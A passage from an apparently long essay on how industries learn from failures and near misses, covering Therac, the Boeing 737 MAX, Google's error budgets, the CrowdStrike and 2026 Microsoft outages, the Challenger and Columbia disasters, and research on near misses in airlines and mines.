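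Hoare's answer was mostly good, ordinary engineering. Colleagues reviewed each other's designs before anyone wrote code. Good managers treated a failed test as evidence of a problem in how the team worked. Programmers added checks for errors that should never occur. Earlier research had also given them languages that made some mistakes impossible.

He explained the success of debugging by comparing errors to two kinds of mosquito. Some bite almost at once, and programmers swat them. The rest are far more numerous but hardly ever bite. In a mature system, a typical remaining error might not recur for 5,000 years, so it is hardly worth correcting.

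MacKenzie instead proposed a "self-negating prophecy", in which the software was full of errors but the fear of those errors kept people alive. Designers believed that computers were dangerous, so they were slow to give them control over anything that could kill. When they did, they added mechanical interlocks, backup systems and containment.

Hoare's explanation works well for telephone exchanges and, later, for internet companies, where a failure usually means a dropped call or a lost page. It works less well where the first failure is fatal, because debugging depends on users running into the errors. Hoare himself said that silently resetting suspicious data, one of the telephone engineers' best tricks, could hardly be recommended for air traffic control.

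Computers may have killed few people before 1993 because they controlled few dangerous things. MacKenzie had no figures for how many hours people had depended on computers for their safety, so he could not calculate a death rate. The limited use of computers partly overlaps with his own explanation, since caution was one reason for it. Cost and slow hardware were others, and they would have limited use even if designers had not feared failure. Hellige's criticism suggests another possibility, that the danger may never have been as great as those warning of it claimed.

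The two Therac machines are the nearest thing to an experiment. They came from the same company and shared a programming fault, which blew fuses on the machine with hardware interlocks and killed people on the machine without them. This strongly supports MacKenzie's claim that defences outside the software were saving lives. It is weaker support for his idea that prophecies of disaster prompted those defences. AECL may have fitted interlocks to its older machines simply because radiotherapy machines had always had them, rather than in response to a computer scientist's warning.

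MacKenzie is probably right about systems that can kill, and Hoare about nearly all others. If fear keeps the defences in place, software is also vulnerable to the decline that Hudson saw in successful companies. The blown fuses in Chicago were near misses that could have warned AECL, but they looked like a minor nuisance.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

By the 2010s airliners were very safe. In 2017 nobody died in a commercial passenger jet crash worldwide. On 29 October 2018 a nearly new Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing 189 people. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed near Addis Ababa, killing 157. The two crashes killed more than ten times as many people as all the software errors on MacKenzie's list.

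The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down by moving the stabiliser on the tail. MCAS relied on a single sensor on the side of the nose. In both crashes that sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was far too high. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down and the pilots pulled it back up, until they lost control.

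The code did what Boeing had specified, so even perfect compliance with DO-178 would not have prevented the crashes. The standard requires more effort the worse the effects of a failure could be, so it depends on someone judging those effects correctly. Boeing had rated an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", two steps below catastrophic, because it assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and react within seconds. But in 2012 one of its own test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and called the result catastrophic. Boeing later let MCAS move the stabiliser about four times as far as in the original design, without fully updating the documents it gave the FAA.

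Boeing left MCAS, a powerful new system on the 737 MAX, out of the pilots' manual, largely for financial reasons. It wanted airlines to be able to move pilots to the MAX without expensive simulator training, and had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each plane if regulators required any. Drawing attention to MCAS would have made it harder to avoid the training. Many pilots first heard of the system after the Lion Air crash.

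The FAA let the MAX keep flying after its first fatal crash while Boeing worked on the software. It reminded pilots of an existing emergency procedure, and it estimated that without a fix the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, or roughly one every three years. The second crash came less than five months after the first. Regulators around the world then grounded the MAX, and it stayed grounded in the United States for 20 months.

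The revised MCAS compares two sensors, acts only once each time they show the nose too high, and can no longer overpower the pilots. Pilots now train for it in a simulator. In December 2020 Congress passed a law that requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about systems like MCAS. The law also protects company engineers who check designs for the FAA from pressure by their managers. In 2024 the FAA extended its requirement for a formal safety management system from airlines to aircraft makers.

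That January a panel blew out of the side of an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight, because workers at Boeing's factory had not put back four bolts. All 177 people on board survived. The following month an expert review that Congress had ordered after the crashes reported a "disconnect" between Boeing's senior managers and the rest of its staff over safety culture. This time the FAA acted before a fatal accident, grounding the affected planes within a day and limiting Boeing to building 38 MAX jets a month. It raised the limit to 42 in October 2025.

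## Online services, 2003 to today: a reliability culture built on recoverable outages

When a search engine or a video service fails, its users usually lose minutes, and engineers can often repair it the same day. The companies that run these services have had almost no deaths to learn from, but many still look for hazards in advance, study minor failures and stop releasing software when too much has gone wrong. They are the closest precedent for AI developers, whose failures have also been mostly recoverable.

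Google began to organise this work in 2003, when Ben Treynor Sloss set up a team of software engineers to keep its services running. Large companies had usually split the job between developers, who wrote the software, and operators, who ran it. Developers wanted to release changes as often as possible, while operators wanted as few as possible because they had to get up at night when a change broke something. Google called its alternative site reliability engineering, or SRE.

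### A budget for failure

Treynor Sloss thought that 100% was the wrong reliability target for almost any service, according to Google staff in Datadog's *Solving Reliability Fears With Service Level Objectives*. Someone with a patchy phone connection can't tell a perfect service from one that works 99.99% of the time, and closing the gap is expensive. An SRE team therefore works in three steps:

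1. It agrees a target with the people responsible for the product, such as 99.9% availability.
2. It subtracts the target from 100%. The remainder, here 0.1%, is the error budget.
3. It releases new software freely while some of the budget is left, and halts releases when the budget runs out.

A 99.9% availability target allows 43.2 minutes of complete outage every 30 days, and each extra nine in the target cuts that allowance by a factor of ten.

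| Target | Outage allowed in 30 days | Failed requests allowed per million |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 7 hours 12 minutes | 10,000 |
| 99.9% | 43.2 minutes | 1,000 |
| 99.99% | 4.3 minutes | 100 |
| 99.999% | 26 seconds | 10 |

*Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) gives sample rules for an online game. If the game exceeds its error budget over four weeks, the team halts every change except security fixes and the most urgent repairs until the service is back within its target. Halting changes makes sense because they cause roughly 70% of Google's outages, and many postmortems start with "We rolled out a new release" (Google Cloud, 2018). If a single incident uses more than a fifth of the budget, or about eight minutes of complete outage, the team must write a review and make at least one top-priority repair.

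The policy lets engineers stop work without winning an argument on the day, because everyone accepted the number beforehand. This gives them more power to stop work than the glazing-mill worker had at du Pont's works in 1818. But the chief technology officer settles any dispute about the budget, and no outsider checks the decision. Alex Hidalgo, who has written a book on reliability targets, complains that most real situations need more options than shipping features or halting them.

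### Small releases and deliberate faults

Engineers can make the budget last longer by releasing a change in stages. They send it first to their own colleagues or to perhaps 1% of users, watch the error rate, and widen the release only if nothing goes wrong. They call the first group the canary, after the birds that miners carried to detect gas. If errors rise, they roll back to the previous version.

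Suppose a new version fails completely, and the team needs half an hour to notice and roll back. If every user has the new version, the failure uses 30 of the 43.2 minutes in the month's budget, but if only 1% have it, the failure uses the equivalent of 18 seconds. The team could repeat that smaller failure 144 times in a month without exceeding the budget.

Netflix deliberately caused failures in its own systems. After a corrupted database stopped it from shipping DVDs for three days in 2008, the company moved its systems to servers rented from Amazon, any of which could fail without warning. Its engineers wrote a program called Chaos Monkey that switched off live servers at random during working hours, when staff were there to fix any problems. They later practised handling the loss of an entire region of Amazon's servers.

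This is called fault injection. Like HAZOP in a chemical plant, it finds hazards before they cause an accident. A HAZOP team has to imagine what would happen if a pump stopped, but Netflix could shut down part of its own system and watch what happened. It could take this risk because the worst likely result was that some people's films would pause.

### Blameless postmortems

A blameless postmortem is a written review of a failure that looks for causes in the system and does not punish the people involved. Google's *Postmortem Culture* advises teams to decide in advance which events require one. Its list includes lost data, long outages, any release rollback or traffic rerouting by the on-call engineer, and any fault that a person found because automatic monitoring missed it. Users may never notice some of these events, so the list also covers near misses.

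John Allspaw popularised the term "blameless postmortem" in 2012 while working at the online marketplace Etsy, but the practice is older than online services. A Google engineer told SRE MUC (2023), a meetup in Munich, that such reports are common in aviation and medical engineering, and Google has credited those fields with the blameless approach. Software companies could therefore adopt one of their best habits without deaths of their own, because they borrowed it from people who had learned it from deaths. Genetic engineers similarly borrowed containment from microbiologists.

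The same engineer quoted a warning from Google's book on SRE that incidents may recur "ad infinitum" without a formal process. ICI's accidents recurred in the 1960s even though the company had written reports on them. Google's rule that a serious postmortem must lead to a repair is meant to prevent such recurrences.

### Evidence that the practices work

In a second chapter also called *Postmortem Culture*, Google says its experience shows that blameless reviews make systems more reliable. This is an informed opinion, but Google has no comparison group.

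The largest body of outside evidence comes from DevOps Research and Assessment (DORA), which has surveyed software teams for more than a decade. It asks how often they release changes, how long a change takes to reach users, what share of changes fail and how quickly the team recovers. In 2019 the best group released software 208 times as often as the weakest, and its changes failed about one-seventh as often. The old operators had assumed that frequent releases meant more failures. DORA's explanation is that frequent changes are small, which makes them easier to test and reverse.

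The surveys can't show that this explanation is right. People choose whether to take part, and they estimate their own team's performance. DORA also used these measures to sort the teams into groups, so the groups were bound to differ, though not necessarily in both speed and stability. Skilled engineers may simply be good at both. In 2022 DORA found that reliability practices helped only once a team had adopted them thoroughly. This is plausible because learning takes time, but teams that saw no benefit may also have given up early. Google has owned DORA since 2018 and sells services to the kinds of companies surveyed.

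Netflix had a more direct test in September 2015, when a database service failed in one of Amazon's regions and disrupted many websites for hours. By its own account, Netflix was disrupted only briefly because it had practised moving its customers to other regions. This was only one incident, but Netflix had rehearsed for that specific failure and could compare the result with its rehearsals.

### Why outages were good teachers

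Online services fail often, and the failures are easy to count. In Thurgood's example, the game handles about 36,000 requests a day, of which 36 can fail. If a change halved the failures, and they occurred independently, a few days of records from before and after it would be enough to show the improvement. The hospital with two anaesthetic deaths a year would need about 24 years of records to detect the same improvement. Real outages come in bursts, so an engineer would need more than a few days of records, but probably only weeks.

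Failures are also hard to hide. Millions of users notice when their email stops working, whereas anaesthetists could tell a family that the patient had not tolerated the drug. A company loses sales or advertising revenue while its service is down, so executives have a reason to pay for prevention even if they care little about safety. Engineers also have a personal stake in preventing failures, because they often have to repair their own software at night. The du Ponts had a greater stake because they lived beside their mills.

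Quick correction matters as much as quick feedback. A team that rolls back a bad release can fix it and try again the same afternoon, with the same people and nearly the same system. ICI's engineers had to wait for the next plant to try again, and an avalanche victim may not survive to do so.

A field without these advantages is unlikely to learn as much from its recoverable failures. The skiers Johnson and colleagues describe also got constant feedback, but most of it made bad decisions seem fine.

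### Harm that a budget cannot cover

An error budget treats failures as interchangeable. Forty-three one-minute outages use about as much of it as one 43-minute outage, and the budget resets every month. This is reasonable if a failed request means someone has to reload a page. If the requests were doses of radiation, a 99.9% target would permit 1,000 wrong doses in every million, and resetting the budget would not undo the harm to patients.

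Treynor Sloss named pacemakers and anti-lock brakes as exceptions to the rule against aiming for 100% reliability. Aircraft regulators are similarly strict about software that could destroy an airliner, allowing one failure in a billion hours. But exceptions are harder to recognise when the product is a general tool and its maker doesn't know what customers have connected to it.

Average reliability is also a poor predictor of rare disasters. A company can meet its target every month and then send one faulty file to all its customers.

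### CrowdStrike, 19 July 2024

CrowdStrike makes Falcon, security software that monitors a company's computers for attacks. Part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of the Windows operating system, where an error can crash the whole computer.

CrowdStrike sent out two kinds of update. Its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that new program code went first to the company's own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone else. Customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. "Rapid Response Content", data describing the latest signs of an attack, was not released in stages because attackers move quickly and CrowdStrike wanted to keep up.

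CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) describes how the fault passed every check:

1. In February 2024 a new version of Falcon introduced a template for detecting one type of attack. The template had 21 fields, but the program supplied only 20 values.
2. Testers put a wildcard, which matches anything, in the last field. The program therefore never looked for the missing value. Four data updates in March and April worked for the same reason.
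3. On 19 July a new update required something specific in the last field. CrowdStrike's automatic validator approved it, because the validator also expected 21 values.
4. Falcon tried to read a value that did not exist, and Windows crashed.

CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. By then, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*, the update had disabled about 8.5 million computers, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Withdrawing it did little to help those already affected, because a machine that crashes as it starts cannot download a correction. Someone had to go to each one and repair it by hand. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and some hospitals postponed elective surgery.

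If CrowdStrike had first sent the file to 1% of those computers and waited a few minutes, about 85,000 would have crashed. It already released code in stages like this, but not this file. It said it had released the file partly because earlier updates had gone well, which is an example of McCammon's familiarity trap.

Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, tried to measure the effect on American hospitals. They already had a system that scanned hospitals' internet addresses for signs of ransomware attacks. It detected disruptions at 759 of 2,232 hospitals on the day of the outage. Of the 1,098 services that stopped responding, 239 dealt directly with patients, including systems for viewing scans and monitoring unborn babies. Most recovered within six hours, but a few were down for more than two days.

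The scans could show that a service had stopped responding, but not why, whether staff had found a way round it, or whether any patient was harmed. Tully and colleagues knew of no organisation that tracked such outages across the country as they happened. Nobody could count the injured patients, if there were any, even though CrowdStrike could count its disabled computers almost to the percentage point.

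### What CrowdStrike changed

CrowdStrike published its first explanation within five days and a full technical account 13 days later. It had already added a check that stops Falcon from reading past the end of its list, and another that compares the number of fields with the number of values when engineers build the program. CrowdStrike now sends new data to a canary group first and then to increasingly larger groups, pausing at each stage. Customers can decide when and where to accept it. The company also hired two outside firms to review its code and commissioned an independent review of its quality process.

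CrowdStrike's response was much better than the one AECL gave the hospitals that reported Therac-25 overdoses. The repairs were specific and had dates, and other companies could read about them. However, CrowdStrike chose its own reviewers, and staged releases had been common in the industry for years before it applied them to this data.

Slower releases also leave customers exposed for longer if attackers are already using a new method, because most of them must wait while CrowdStrike watches a canary group. Thurgood's policy allows for this by exempting security fixes from the halt, but those fixes include some of the most urgent changes, and perhaps the most hurried.

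### Google and Cloudflare in 2025

Google itself had a similar failure on 12 June 2025. In May its engineers had added code to a system that checks whether customers may use its cloud services. They released the code region by region, but the faulty part never ran because no data had yet triggered it. On 12 June someone added a policy with blank fields. Google's database copied the policy around the world within seconds, and the code crashed everywhere. Most regions recovered within about two hours, but one took longer because its restarting servers overloaded the database they depended on.

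That November the internet company Cloudflare distributed a data file that had doubled in size by mistake. The file exceeded a size limit in the company's traffic-handling software, which crashed, and many well-known websites became unreachable for hours.

In all three cases the company had released code cautiously and then sent data everywhere at once. A program may do something new when its data changes, though engineers tend to think of data as harmless. Google's staff had put this principle in writing in Thurgood's 2018 policy, which explicitly counted data changes as releases. The CrowdStrike outage had also given the industry a detailed public example 11 months before Google's failure. Companies can fail to learn from each other's outages even when they publish excellent postmortems.

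### Microsoft and the outages of November 2026

On 12 November 2026, Microsoft's email service and many of its other office programs failed for 23 hours and 50 minutes. For anyone who lost access throughout, that was as much downtime as a 99.9% availability target allows in 33 months. The defect was introduced by an update in July. *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Microsoft had tested the update under heavy load, but mainly on weaker machines with fewer processor cores, where the fault was less severe.

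The update ran worldwide without trouble for more than three months. Then three ordinary events coincided, according to Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026): maintenance had taken some servers out of use, traffic from the Teams chat service moved to the email servers, and North American demand reached its daily peak. Servers began to freeze. The system sent their traffic to healthy servers, which then froze too, until more than 80% had stopped responding.

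Rollback failed for a different reason than at CrowdStrike. The change was too old for Microsoft's usual tools to reverse quickly, so engineers had to write a new update. A staged release catches only faults that appear while someone is monitoring the rollout.

Microsoft published its final report eight days after the outage. The company took about 20 minutes to send customers the first notice and plans to improve its automated notices by the end of 2026, according to Slashdot's *Microsoft Admits Some Emails Bounced During Global Outlook Outage, Reveals New Failures* (2026). 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* reports that some other remedies extend into 2027 or have no date yet.

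In *Incidents in the news* (2026), the reliability engineer Lorin Hochstein listed nine prominent US outages in six days, none of them reported as an attack. At Workday, which runs payroll for other companies, the backup site unexpectedly wrote to the live databases. Restoring old code does not repair data that such a fault has changed. At the National Security Agency, a patch for recently discovered vulnerabilities slowed the internal network. ABC News' *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* (2026) reports the same explanation for other outages, but Hochstein found explicit support for it only in the agency's case.

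The most disruptive failure hit American air traffic control on 13 November. A communications network became overloaded and destabilised 17 of the 22 centres that direct aircraft between airports. The FAA stopped departures across the country, and airlines cancelled about 12,462 flights that day, though not all because of the fault, according to EconoTimes' *Separate U.S. Technology Failures Disrupt Flights, Email and Banking* (2026). The FAA suspected a new router and was still investigating. It could limit the danger by keeping aircraft on the ground, which was unpopular but safe.

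Guests at a hotel in the Phantasialand theme park, near Cologne, had no such protection when, on the same Friday, an automatic system put too much chlorine into the hotel pool. A sensor detected the problem, but the warning was an email, and the Microsoft outage stopped it from arriving. Fifteen people were hurt and four went to hospital (Marschner, 2026, *15 Verletzte nach Microsoft-Störung im Phantasialand*). A siren beside the pool would have worked despite the outage. Microsoft's engineers had no way of knowing that a swimming pool's alarm depended on their servers.

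## Research on learning from near misses and deaths, 1986 to today

In the early 1980s, the boosters on NASA's space shuttle kept suffering damage on flights that ended safely. This made the danger harder for engineers to recognize than the failure of an online service, which engineers usually notice within minutes. On 28 January 1986, the shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch, and all seven people on board died.

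### Challenger's O-rings

The shuttle's solid-fuel boosters came in sections, and pairs of rubber O-rings sealed the joints against hot gas. In November 1981, on the shuttle's second flight, gas eroded one of the rings. The design allowed for no erosion, but the shuttle landed safely, as it did on later flights with damaged rings.

Managers took the safe landings as evidence that the joints could tolerate some damage. When gas had burned a third of the way through a ring, NASA called this a safety factor of three. The physicist Richard Feynman, who sat on the commission that investigated the Challenger disaster, objected that erosion meant the equipment was not working as its designers expected, so the damage might be worse next time. *Reflections on safety*, an essay by a former spacecraft test engineer, quotes Feynman's warning that a danger that had not caused a catastrophe before came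 with "no guarantee that it will not the next time".

The night before the launch was freezing. Engineers at Thiokol, which made the boosters, recommended a postponement, but NASA's managers objected and Thiokol's managers gave in. The records contained better evidence than either side used. All four earlier flights with joints at 63°F (17°C) or colder had ring damage, compared with only three of the 20 warmer flights. If temperature made no difference, the chance that all four cold flights would be among the seven with damage was about 1 in 300. But the discussion that night concentrated on the flights with damage, which had taken place at 53°F to 75°F and showed no clear pattern. It left out the flights without damage, which showed that warm joints usually held.

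Diane Vaughan, who studied the decision for years, concluded that the managers had not knowingly broken NASA's rules. Vaughan found the same sequence repeating itself before the disaster:

1. Engineers found damage that the design did not allow for.
2. They reported it, and NASA formally recognised a risk.
3. Engineers and managers studied the damage and found reasons to think the joint would still hold.
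4. They formally accepted the risk, so damage of that kind became something they expected.
5. The shuttle flew and returned, and the next review began from a more lenient standard.

This is what Vaughan meant by the normalisation of deviance. Feynman put more weight on the pressure to keep to a launch schedule, which led people to relax safety criteria "subtly, and often with apparently logical arguments". Vaughan's account is more worrying for anyone who relies on near-miss reports. Reporting and studying damage is one of the four signs of maturity, and NASA did both, but it then used its studies to justify flying.

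### What a clean record can prove

NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100,000 per flight, while its engineers put it at about 1 in 100. The 24 safe flights before the Challenger accident could not show which estimate was right, because a run that long was almost certain under the managers' estimate and still 79% likely under the engineers'. By the end of the programme, NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or 1 in 67.5.

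Statisticians have a shortcut for judging such records, called the rule of three. If each trial has a probability *p* of killing someone, the chance of no deaths in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest death rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that would produce such a record only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

When *p* is small, the left side is close to e^(−*np*). The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so *np* is about 3, and:

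*p* ≈ 3/*n*

| Trials without a death | Highest death rate the record leaves open |
|---|---|
| 24 | About 1 in 8 |
| 1,000 | 3 per 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 3 per 10,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 3 per million |

A surgical team that has done 10,000 operations without a death therefore cannot rule out a death rate of 3 per 10,000, which is higher than the Institute of Medicine's figure for American anaesthesia in the 1980s. The true rate may be far lower, and there may be good reasons to think so, but they would have to come from evidence other than the team's record.

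The rule also applies only if every trial carries the same risk. Challenger took off in air 15°F colder than at any earlier launch, so the previous 24 flights were poor evidence even for the modest claim the rule supports.

Near misses can narrow the range because they are more common than deaths. Suppose earlier records show one death for every 100 near misses of a certain kind. A death rate of 3 per 10,000 operations would then imply about 300 near misses per 10,000. If the team has found only 30, its death rate is probably closer to 0.3 per 10,000. However, establishing the ratio requires counting deaths somewhere, and a team that fails to notice or report nine-tenths of its near misses would look ten times safer than it is.

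### Columbia and the navy's submarines

After Challenger, NASA grounded the shuttle for more than two and a half years and redesigned the booster joints. It then flew 87 missions without losing a crew. Even at the programme's eventual loss rate, the chance of a run that long was about 27%.

During those years NASA also got used to pieces of insulating foam breaking off the external fuel tank at launch and hitting the shuttle, although the design did not allow for this either. In October 2002 a piece hit one of Atlantis's boosters, and NASA kept flying. In January 2003 foam from the same part of the tank struck Columbia's left wing. Engineers asked for pictures of the wing in orbit, but managers did not obtain them. On 1 February hot gas entered the damaged wing as Columbia re-entered the atmosphere, and the shuttle broke apart, killing its crew of seven.

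strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure* reports that the investigators of the Columbia disaster went through 30,000 documents and conducted more than 200 interviews. The strike on Atlantis three months earlier had revealed the same hazard but attracted far less attention. The investigators concluded that NASA had never fixed the organisational failings behind the loss of Challenger. Budget cuts in the 1990s had made matters worse. Columbia is strong evidence that deaths are not sufficient to produce a strong safety culture, because NASA had capable engineers, a public inquiry and a detailed diagnosis of what had gone wrong with Challenger.

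Shortly before Columbia's last flight, NASA had been studying a more successful response to deaths, the SUBSAFE programme, which the US Navy set up in 1963 after losing the submarine Thresher. SUBSAFE covers the parts that keep water out of a submarine or let it surface in an emergency. Builders must document that each of these parts meets the requirements before the navy certifies the vessel. Staff also learn about the loss of Thresher in annual training, including those who joined decades later.

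Between 1915 and 1963 the navy lost 16 submarines to accidents, about one every three years. At that rate it would have lost about 20 more by now, but it has never lost a SUBSAFE-certified submarine. The Scorpion, which sank in 1968 with 99 men, was not certified. *Reflections on safety* says schedule pressure kept it from being certified and that this led to its loss, though investigators never established why it sank. Submarines had also improved a great deal since 1915, so SUBSAFE doesn't explain the whole drop in losses. Still, SUBSAFE officials could withhold a certificate, while NASA's safety staff had no such power and depended for money on the shuttle programme they were supposed to check.

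### Perrow, the high-reliability researchers and Sagan's test

The sociologist Charles Perrow thought that even an excellent safety culture could not prevent accidents in some technologies. He developed this view, called normal accident theory, after Three Mile Island, and based it on two properties. In a system with high interactive complexity, parts affect one another in ways that neither designers nor operators foresee. In a tightly coupled system, one failure leads to the next too quickly for anyone to step in. A system with both will sooner or later have an accident that nobody could have predicted. Extra safety devices may not help, because they add parts that can interact. Perrow wanted to abandon nuclear power and nuclear weapons, but thought societies could tolerate chemical plants and airlines and make them safer.

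A group at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, studied organisations that seemed to refute this. They spent time on aircraft carriers, in air traffic control centres and at a nuclear plant, which they called high-reliability organisations. These organisations trained constantly, kept backups for people as well as equipment, and let whoever knew most take charge in an emergency. In one well-known story, a sailor on a carrier reported losing a tool on the flight deck, where a jet engine might suck it in. The ship diverted all its aircraft to bases on land, and the next day the officers publicly thanked the sailor.

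The political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two theories on American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). Both sides could explain why no accidental nuclear war had happened, since Perrow never said when an accident would come, but they disagreed about what the records should contain. If the high-reliability researchers were right, Sagan expected to find few dangerous incidents and serious efforts to learn from them. The case seemed likely to favour them because the armed forces tried extraordinarily hard to prevent an accidental detonation or launch.

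Sagan instead found a long series of near misses. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it and set off a sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, somebody had wired the alarm wrongly, so it sounded the signal for pilots to take off in fighters with nuclear weapons. An officer drove onto the runway flashing his headlights to stop them.

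In January 1968 a bomber with four hydrogen bombs crashed near Thule, in Greenland. It had been circling to watch an early-warning radar station, so that if the station lost contact, the crew could tell a Soviet attack from a broken cable. If the bomber had hit the station, the crash might have looked very much like an attack. This supports Perrow's point about safety devices, because the bomber was there as a backup.

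Sagan concluded that normal accident theory explained the evidence better. Commanders had often hidden incidents or blamed individuals, which made the incidents harder to learn from. The high-reliability researchers replied that they had never promised perfect safety, only described how some organisations do unusually well. They could also point out that the officer in Wisconsin did stop the fighters. Sagan's test is better at showing that the weapons system was more dangerous than its record suggested than at showing that accidents are inevitable.

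In *Learning from Incidents*, Cooke (2003) tried to connect the theories through a model of how organisations learn. If an organisation investigates its incidents and fixes their causes, accidents can become rarer, though never impossible. This is a sensible compromise, but it depends on people treating a near miss as a warning.

### Experiments on lucky escapes

People often treat a near miss as a success. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager. The manager's mission succeeded in one version of the story, escaped disaster by luck in another, and failed in a third. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and gave a clearly lower rating only to the manager whose mission failed.

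In a second set of experiments, people who had information about earlier near misses chose a riskier option than people who had none. A safe outcome is some evidence of safety, so it can be rational to relax a little. If someone thinks a launch is equally likely to have a 1% or a 10% chance of disaster, the average is 5.5%, and one safe launch should lower it only to about 5.3%. But Dillon and Tinsley found that their participants felt safer without necessarily having lowered their estimate of the probability. If so, giving managers better statistics may not make them more careful.

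A likely cause of this effect is outcome bias, the habit of judging a decision by how it turned out. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated a 1988 experiment on this bias with 692 participants instead of the original 20, after registering their plans in advance. Everyone read about a 55-year-old man with a heart condition and an operation that kills 8% of patients. Some read that the operation had succeeded and others that it had failed, and all of them rated the decision to operate.

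People who read about a success rated the same decision 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations higher than people who read about a failure. If one person were picked at random from each group, the one who read about the success would give the higher rating about 71% to 78% of the time. The bias also appeared among people who said that outcomes should not count, at 0.64 standard deviations. These findings make the results of the near-miss experiments easier to believe, though they do not replicate those experiments.

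Near misses can also frighten people, depending on how they see them. Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011), in *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes*, argued that people who hear of earlier lucky escapes may do less to protect themselves. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) distinguished two ways of seeing the same escape. If a storm passes and the house is undamaged, the owner may think the house is strong, which the researchers call a resilient near miss. If the storm drops a tree a metre from the bedroom, the owner is more likely to think that disaster almost happened and to buy insurance. They call this a vulnerable near miss.

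*Interpreting Near Misses*, published by AIHA, an American association of workplace health specialists, says that people find near misses reassuring far more often than alarming. Behaviour outside the laboratory is less consistent. PreventionWeb describes a study of South Carolina residents who had evacuated for Hurricane Bertha, which then missed them. The study found no "cry wolf" effect when Hurricane Fran approached, and the earlier, unnecessary evacuation played only a minor part in people's decisions.

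### Airlines

Airlines offer a better test than questionnaires because they record both accidents and near misses. Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016), in *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses*, analysed American carriers from 1990 to 2007. The carriers improved after their own and other airlines' accidents, and after near misses in which the danger was obvious. They did not improve after near misses without a clear warning of serious danger.

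In an earlier study, *Learning from Complexity*, Haunschild and Sullivan (2002) examined what kind of experience teaches most. They collected data on 1,346 accidents and incidents at 310 American airlines between 1983 and 1997, sorted the causes into 23 categories, and measured how varied each airline's causes had been over the previous three years.

Airlines had fewer accidents and incidents when their earlier ones had more varied causes. The average rate was about 4 per 100,000 departures. An increase of one standard deviation in the variety of causes within each event was associated with 0.88 fewer per 100,000 departures, a drop of about a fifth. The same increase in variety across all of an airline's events was associated with 1.66 fewer, or about two-fifths. The benefit was mainly for airlines that flew few types of aircraft. Airlines with mixed fleets seemed to learn more from the rest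 of the industry.

An airline executive gave the researchers an example of how variety helps. Within a year, one pilot took off without having the plane de-iced, and a maintenance crew forgot to replace covers on two engines, which then lost their oil in flight. Each case on its own looked like an individual mistake, but together they led the airline to notice that its emphasis on leaving on time was making staff rush. A second icing accident might only have led it to discipline another pilot.

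Near misses supply much of this variety. Between 1986 and 1996, the nine largest airlines each averaged about three accidents and 18 serious incidents a year. Fatal accidents happened only about once in three million flights, so an airline that studied only fatal accidents would have had almost nothing to compare.

Haunschild and Sullivan also describe an airline that failed to learn from another. In 1995 British Airways recommended changes to a water deflector on Concorde. Air France, the only other airline that flew the plane, had not made them when one of its Concordes crashed in 2000 and killed 113 people.

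### Coal mines and rockets

Mine operators seem to learn a great deal from deaths but soon forget it. *These Lives Will Not Be Lost in Vain* (Madsen, 2009) studied American coal mining. A fatal accident cut the likelihood of another at the same mine by about 85%, but the effect faded and was gone after five years, according to BYU News' *On 2-year-anniversary of disaster, BYU study on mine safety finds Crandall Canyon*.

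Five years is much shorter than the usual gap between deaths. At the 2025 death rate, a mine with 100 workers would average one death about every 77 years. On Madsen's figures, the lesson would have faded long before the next death was likely. SUBSAFE retells the story of the Thresher disaster every year to try to prevent this. Madsen recommended paying more attention to minor accidents, which happen often enough to keep people alert.

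Madsen and Vinit Desai then studied organisations that launch satellites, rockets and shuttles. They found that the organisations learned more from failed launches than successful ones, and that knowledge from successes faded sooner, according to University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010). Most launches carry no crew, so most of these failures destroyed expensive hardware without killing anyone. If the finding is right, a failure has to be costly and hard to hide for an organisation to learn from it, but it need not be fatal.

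### Finding learning in random numbers

That finding may be partly an artifact of the method. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* identifies a flaw in a common way of measuring learning and lists the rocket study and Haunschild and Sullivan's airline study among those that used similar methods.

Researchers often use an organisation's running totals of successes and failures to predict whether its next attempt will fail. Critics of this method simulated 1,000 attempts, each with the same 1% chance of failure, so no learning was possible. When they applied the method to these data, the results still indicated that failures led to improvement.

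Splitting the record after each failure shows why. Each stretch is a run of successes that ends in a failure. The total of successes rises until the failure occurs, so the method makes accumulated success look dangerous. The total of failures then rises by one and a new run of successes begins, so the method makes the failure look beneficial. Running totals also invalidate the usual tests of statistical significance, which makes these false results look convincing.

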